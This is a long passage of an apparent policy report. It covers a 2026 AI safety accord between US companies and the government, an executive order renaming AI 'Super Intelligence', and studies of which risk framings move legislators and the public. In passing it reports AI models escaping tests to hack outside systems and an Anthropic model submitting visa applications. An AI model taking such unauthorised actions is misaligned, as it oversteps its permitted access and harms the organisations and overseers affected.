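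The Accord includes only the part of the loss-of-control narrative that had already happened. Its clause on hacking most clearly reflects recent events. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Coxon's warning is not reflected in the same way, as the layers do not limit how capable a model may become or require any company to pause.

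The Accord borrowed its structure from another source, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting fraud destroyed the energy company Enron. The Act's main parts are internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors, and every company involved in the Accord already knew this form. The Accord left out the Act's possible prison terms for executives who knowingly certify false accounts, and the public board that inspects auditors.

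The Accord still went further in some ways than the voluntary promises companies made to Biden's White House in 2023. It adds an outside check on a company's controls, similar to the audits that California's legislators removed from SB 53, and it applies to training, which the EU's rules may not cover. A public promise can also become legally enforceable without anyone intending it. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken promise to consumers as deception, and a company that writes the Accord's measures into its published framework under SB 53 would have to follow them in California.

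The same day, while Sam Altman was giving a speech to developers, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If so, OpenAI already had people doing the work of the second layer, and they had found the problem, but nobody could overrule the executives. This suggests the test will be whether the board committee, whose members the company chooses, can overrule executives as it is supposed to.

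The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump. The text allows both readings because it mentions that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

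That preference predated the September warnings. Trump's June order also made access to models before release voluntary, and set the period at a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing such models, arguing that Congress needed to see it to write its own safeguards. So the government had a voluntary arrangement with the companies before Coxon posted anything, and the Accord extended it. The incidents and the alarm in Congress probably explain the Accord's timing and its mention of hacking, but they did not change the voluntary approach.

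### Renaming AI

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order requires the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a clause under which officials "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old term where the order applies.

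The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the order gives "super intelligence" the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set.

| Text | What "superintelligence" means | Includes a spam filter? | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly all mental tasks | No | Prohibit it until it is safe and the public wants it |
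| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, September 2025 | AI that works on its own for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most fields, and might modify itself to escape control | No | Test for it and plan how to prevent or manage it |
| Executive Order 14434, September 2026 | Anything that already counted as AI in federal law | Yes | Promote it |

Campaigners used "superintelligence" to mean AI that nobody should build yet. The order applies the word even to the spam filters that federal agencies already use. Someone who now asks the government to prohibit superintelligence is therefore asking, in the government's terms, for a ban on all AI.

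There is no good evidence that Trump meant to weaken the campaign. He had already renamed a gulf, as the headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, notes, and he has given a simpler reason for this change. According to Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, he said in early December, "It's not artificial, it's super." He added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", which is closer to what the campaigners mean by superintelligence than anything in his order's definition.

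The rebranding makes the narrative harder to trace. A federal document that mentioned superintelligence before 29 September 2026 was some evidence that its author had read or heard the warnings, but an author who has used the word since then may only have been following instructions.

It is unclear how far the new name will spread. The order does not change existing laws, regulations or contracts, and Wiley warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws and industry standards. Giella found in December that some agencies were still writing "AI". Trump has also asked Congress to adopt his term. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had until 28 November to send him a draft legal definition, which could matter more than the name. If the definition covers only very capable systems, it would bring the government closer to the campaigners' meaning. If it only replaces "artificial"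 with "super", any future law on superintelligence in the older sense would need a different word.

The book's main remedy was an international treaty, which Yudkowsky and Soares wanted because one country's ban would not bind the others. Kratsios had already rejected that approach on 23 September, when he told the United Nations Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. The administration opposed a treaty partly because it was determined to stay ahead of other countries, above all China.

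Some people inside the companies kept using the older meaning. Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer of Meta, which had signed the Accord, warned that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. Basu noted that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every serious risk in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the phrase does not prove what Anthropic's leaders believe. Still, lawyers check a prospectus line by line, and this one contains the extinction narrative, which no American statute does.

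### Auditors by New Year's Eve

*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to oversee superintelligence, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, had run the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knew auditors and board committees well. Scott Kupor, one of the vice chairs, had been a senior partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

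An Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force took its first "action" in response, before formally adopting a charter in mid-October.

The Accord contained no dates, but on 3 December, after a meeting with the task force, the six companies accepted some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

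| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls, and try to convene its independent directors to check compliance |

Oddly, each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any standards for the auditor to apply, and those standards will be the company's own. The companies have promised to hire auditors but have set no deadline for finishing the audits. An accountant can check a company's books against rules that apply to everyone. Until the six companies agree on shared standards, which they have promised to work on, their auditors could approve six different levels of safety.

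Two proposals for federal AI legislation were circulating in Congress late in the year, a revised FRONTIER Act and an outline of a SAFE AI Act. The November elections also changed control in Congress, so the Democrats who had put the subject off until 2027 will have a chance to act on it after they take their seats on 3 January. The companies should have named their auditors by then, but legislators who want to know whether the Accord works will probably not have a finished audit.

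## What experiments and text studies show about which framings work

Case histories can show a phrase moving from a campaign into a law, but not whether a different phrase would have worked better, because there is no second version of the same bill argued for differently. Experiments come closer to answering that question because researchers assign messages at random, so a difference between groups that is too large to be chance must come from the messages. Text studies count themes across many official documents, which shows what concerns officials took up but not why.

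### Emails to state legislators

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, inviting them to a webinar that December. Each office received one of six versions at random. Some versions contained a story, some contained expert information with a fact sheet, and the control versions only described the think tank. Each type had one version about economic and technological competition and one about ethics. The stories included growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.

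The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked through to the material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, a difference too small to rank one above the other. Both percentages are relative, so if 10 in 100 control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would mean about 13 in 100. The ethical and economic frames did equally well.

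A story worked just as well as facts with legislators, although many people assume that legislators want facts above all on a technical subject. Offices engaged more in better-resourced legislatures and in states with little earlier experience of AI policy.

Clicks don't reliably measure support for legislation, though. An aide may have clicked without telling the legislator, and an opponent of regulation has as much reason to read a fact sheet as a supporter. Equal interest across parties also evidently doesn't produce equal support for a law. Schiff and Schiff found that the ethical frame did equally well regardless of party, but in Jacobson and colleagues' survey of state legislators from the same winter, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to support formal regulation.

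The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT, and neither frame mentioned extinction or children's chatbots. More recently, *Persuasion with Precision*, a report by Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd (2026) for the consultancy Teneo, combined a poll of 102 British MPs with a survey of 2,004 adults and a randomised test of arguments about AI. Finding out which argument would change MPs' minds requires random assignment, because a poll shows only what they already worry about.

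### Does extinction distract from present harms?

Kayser-Bril and other critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination and deepfakes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether this happens in individual readers, using three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

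Headlines about catastrophe made participants more afraid of it but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more than catastrophe did. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction hypothesis, in which a reader has a fixed amount of worry and directs it at whichever danger is in the news.

Institutions may behave differently from individuals, who can worry about two things at once. A committee that spends a day on loss of control cannot spend the same day on hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but says the result leaves open what happens to official agendas, research funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue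 that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Some changes look like institutional distraction. Britain's AI Security Institute stopped working on bias, and the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice removed discrimination from the main list of risks. But ministers and drafters had other reasons for both decisions, including pressure from Washington and the difficulty of agreeing on tests. Isolating the effect of the extinction narrative would require comparing budgets, staff and hearing time in similar institutions that did and did not adopt it.

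### From agreement to action

Many Americans agree with the extinction narrative when a pollster asks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll that used the Center for AI Safety's sentence word for word and found that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed. But agreeing with a survey statement takes little effort, and campaigns need people to sign, write, march or vote.

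In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages would make people act. The researchers came from the agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which studies and promotes public engagement with AI risk. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. This method, maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

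Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children came second, and their scores varied least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality and mental health scored lower and those about existential risk scored lowest. Some averages depended heavily on a single message. Without one about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real", the mental health theme would have scored zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best about as often as worst.

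According to the paper's summary, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trump voters and the oldest respondents liked the messages about weapons of mass destruction, which may help explain why a security frame works with Republican officials.

*The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (Rogers, Levin and Eubanks, 2026) summarises a larger test by the British research group Social Change Lab. The randomised trial, run in March 2026, tested 11 arguments on 3,467 British adults and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm ranked first and extinction last. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so the trial measured some behaviour as well as intentions.

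| | American test, October 2025 | British trial, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,063 | 3,467 |
| Messages | 18, on six themes | 11 arguments |
| Main measure | Which message is most or least likely to make you act | Willingness to act |
| Strongest theme | Jobs | Environment |
| Weakest theme | Existential risk | Extinction |

The two studies had similar results for extinction but for little else. Jobs ranked first in the American study. In the British one, job loss ranked well below the environment, even though people mentioned job loss more often than any other harm when unprompted. The American study did not test an environmental theme, which might have ranked first there too. Both rankings are also relative, because a forced choice puts some theme last even if all six would persuade many people.

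An experiment by Abel Brodeur and colleagues also supports the finding on the environment. Negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made little difference. The 2023 extinction statement, by contrast, depended on the fame of its signatories, though the experiment did not test messengers as prominent as a Turing Award winner or a company's chief executive.

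Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage most with dangers they can relate to their own lives. These reasons are plausible, but the message test did not measure any of them. In the British trial, anger was the emotion most closely tied to action, ahead of fear and anxiety. That suggests another explanation, since people need someone to blame to feel angry. Rogers and colleagues point out that a data centre requires a planning application and a water permit, which officials can refuse. The extinction sentence identifies no one to blame and no specific proposal that readers could oppose.

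Both groups of researchers have a stake in how campaigners use their results. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise people around everyday concerns to create "policy demand" for measures against AI's larger risks. Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent donors, and that fund has directed more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. The lab registered its trial in advance, which limits anyone's freedom to choose an analysis that suits a donor.

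If campaigners follow this advice, influence will become harder to trace. A group worried mainly about losing control of AI might campaign on jobs or children, and the resulting law would show no sign of that concern.

### What officials write about

Schiff's study of 63 federal strategy documents also found that when ethical concerns did reach specific proposals, agencies often turned them into means to an economic end. For example, agencies recommended trustworthy AI partly because consumers would then adopt more AI. The events and statistics the documents used to show that AI needed attention overwhelmingly concerned economic gains and foreign competition. Almost every document called for public participation, but most concrete recommendations named experts from industry or government.

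In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 and sorted them by frame to study whether the public influences officials at all.

| Tweets about AI | Total | Innovation | Ethics | International competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 4,895,518 | 19% | 5% | 4% |
| Members of Congress | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |

Schiff then tested whether public attention came before attention in Congress. In its simplest form, this kind of model is

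C(t) = a + b × C(t − 1) + c × P(t − 1) + error

Here C is attention in Congress, P is public attention, t is the current period and t − 1 is the previous one. The b term accounts for Congress's tendency to keep discussing the same topics. If c is reliably above zero, a rise in public attention predicts a later rise in congressional attention beyond what Congress's own past attention predicts.

Public attention predicted attention in Congress for AI in general and for the innovation frame, but not for ethics. One possible reason is that members of Congress picked up the subject of ethics elsewhere, for instance from direct contact with researchers and advocates. This seems likely because, by the counts in the table, they devoted more than five times as large a share of their AI tweets to ethics as the public did. Schiff also cautions against reading the results as strict proof of causation.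 Both groups may have reacted to the same news, with the public reacting first.

State governments paid much less attention to extreme risks than the federal and Californian cases might suggest. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, recorded every risk mentioned in the reports of 18 state AI committees and compared them with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 research documents.

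| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance between groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

The zero is striking because the researchers counted any mention, however brief. The comparison is lopsided, however, since the research documents set out to list risks, while many committees were asking how their state could use AI or profit from it. With only 18 reports, each one also moves a figure by more than five percentage points. The 16% for weapons and mass harm is three reports. (The paper's text says 13%, which no whole number of reports out of 18 would produce.)

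The sample also leaves out the texts that brought concerns about loss of control into state law. It includes no report from New York, and for California it uses a 2023 report on generative AI rather than the 2025 report on frontier models that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. So a general committee and a specialist group in the same state can give very different accounts of what AI puts at risk.

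The law requires federal agencies to consider public comments before they finish most rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI to test whether companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. It found that, in comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

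Businesses did not necessarily have less influence, because Tran and colleagues measured what people submitted, not what agencies did with it. Businesses can also lobby, testify and speak to the press, and a regulator may give weight to a large employer's comment even if it cites no sources. The earlier research that Tran and colleagues review gives reason to doubt how much either stories or evidence influence agencies. In a study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Other studies have found that agencies do respond to comments, especially those from well-resourced businesses.

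The study also cannot show how well personal stories work, because the researchers removed short attachments and mass-campaign comments to concentrate on detailed submissions. A parent's one-page account of how a chatbot harmed their child, for example, would have been removed. Individuals wrote about 80% of the 10,452 comments removed for being short.

### Why loss of control gets in anyway

Messages about extinction move the public least, yet governments have written loss of control into declarations, an executive order and state laws. These facts seem to conflict partly because extinction and loss of control are treated as the same message. The messages tested on the public were about human extinction, while officials wrote about "issues of control" or a model that evades its developer. People can accept such a clause without believing that AI threatens human extinction. But that doesn't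 explain why officials took up the concern in the first place. There are three main possible explanations.

| Explanation | Where loss of control should appear | What more public attention should do |
|---|---|---|
| Elite access | Texts by small groups whom worried experts can reach | Little, while the experts keep their access |
| Technical drafting | Definitions, test requirements and reporting duties | Little, if officials can still apply the clauses |
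| Low public attention | Technical texts that few voters follow | Shift the text towards jobs, children or local costs |

The elite-access explanation is that a few well-placed people can persuade a few officials without persuading the public. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a study of the movement concerned with such risks, attributes the movement's rise partly to its close relationships with major donors and its work inside leading laboratories and policy discussions. The state committee reports fit this account, as they show what officials write when most of their advisers come from outside that movement. New Jersey's committee, for instance, heard from 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, Microsoft among them, and three from civic groups. Access for industry in general did not produce warnings about loss of control, so it matters which experts officials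 hear from.

According to the drafting explanation, "evading control" suits a law because an evaluator can test for it and a company can report it. Schiff's study of 63 documents offers some support, since ethical concerns with apparent technical fixes, such as privacy, more often became specific proposals. But weapons risks are at least as easy to write into a test, and only three of the 18 state reports mentioned them. Ease of drafting may help a concern survive once it is in a bill, but it doesn't seem to be what gets it into the bill. It doesn't guarantee survival either, since Colorado repealed its duties on discrimination even though fairness can be measured.

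On low attention, Trippenbach and colleagues cite research by Jason Barabas finding that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on subjects the public ranks low. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But low attention only leaves officials free to choose a policy, as Biden's staff did when they wrote a clause about escaping human control and Trump did when he cancelled it. Explaining the content of the policy therefore also requires one of the other two explanations.

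Events in September 2026 partly tested whether loss of control stays on the agenda only because AI gets little attention. Coxon's warning and the summer's hacking incidents brought AI far more attention, so if that explanation were right, members of Congress should have turned to jobs or data centres. Instead, they proposed kill switches and a ban on superintelligence. The test is only partial because attention in Congress is not the same as attention among voters, and because the incidents had already made loss of control somewhat more concrete, which helps a message do well in tests.

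### What these studies do not measure

None of these studies measures whether a frame changes the text of a law. The legislator experiment ends with a webinar, the public experiments end with an opinion or a petition, and the text studies start from text officials have already written. Leach's analysis of the Senate hearings shows which assumptions senators voiced, but not which ones changed a bill.

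Researchers could extend Schiff and Schiff's design by checking which offices later sponsored AI bills, but there are too few legislators to detect a small effect. Suppose 5% of offices would sponsor such a bill anyway, and a good story raises that to 5.5%. By a common rule of thumb, detecting the difference reliably takes about 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d² offices in each group, where p is the starting share and d is the change. That is 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.005², or about 30,000. The United States has about 7,300 state legislators, so even an experiment that included all of them could detect only a much larger effect than most emails are likely to have.

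Enacted laws are rarer still, and they are not independent of one another. New York copied much of California's text, so a frame that influenced one Californian drafter would seem to have worked in two states. Legislators also talk to each other, so a story sent to one office can reach offices that were not supposed to receive it.

A more practical study would follow amendments instead of whole laws. Researchers could randomly assign committee staff to receive different briefings on the same bill, then record which definitions and duties the staff propose. This would not measure how legislators vote, but it would test framing at the stage where California's legislators removed audits and Colorado's replaced a duty of care with a notice.
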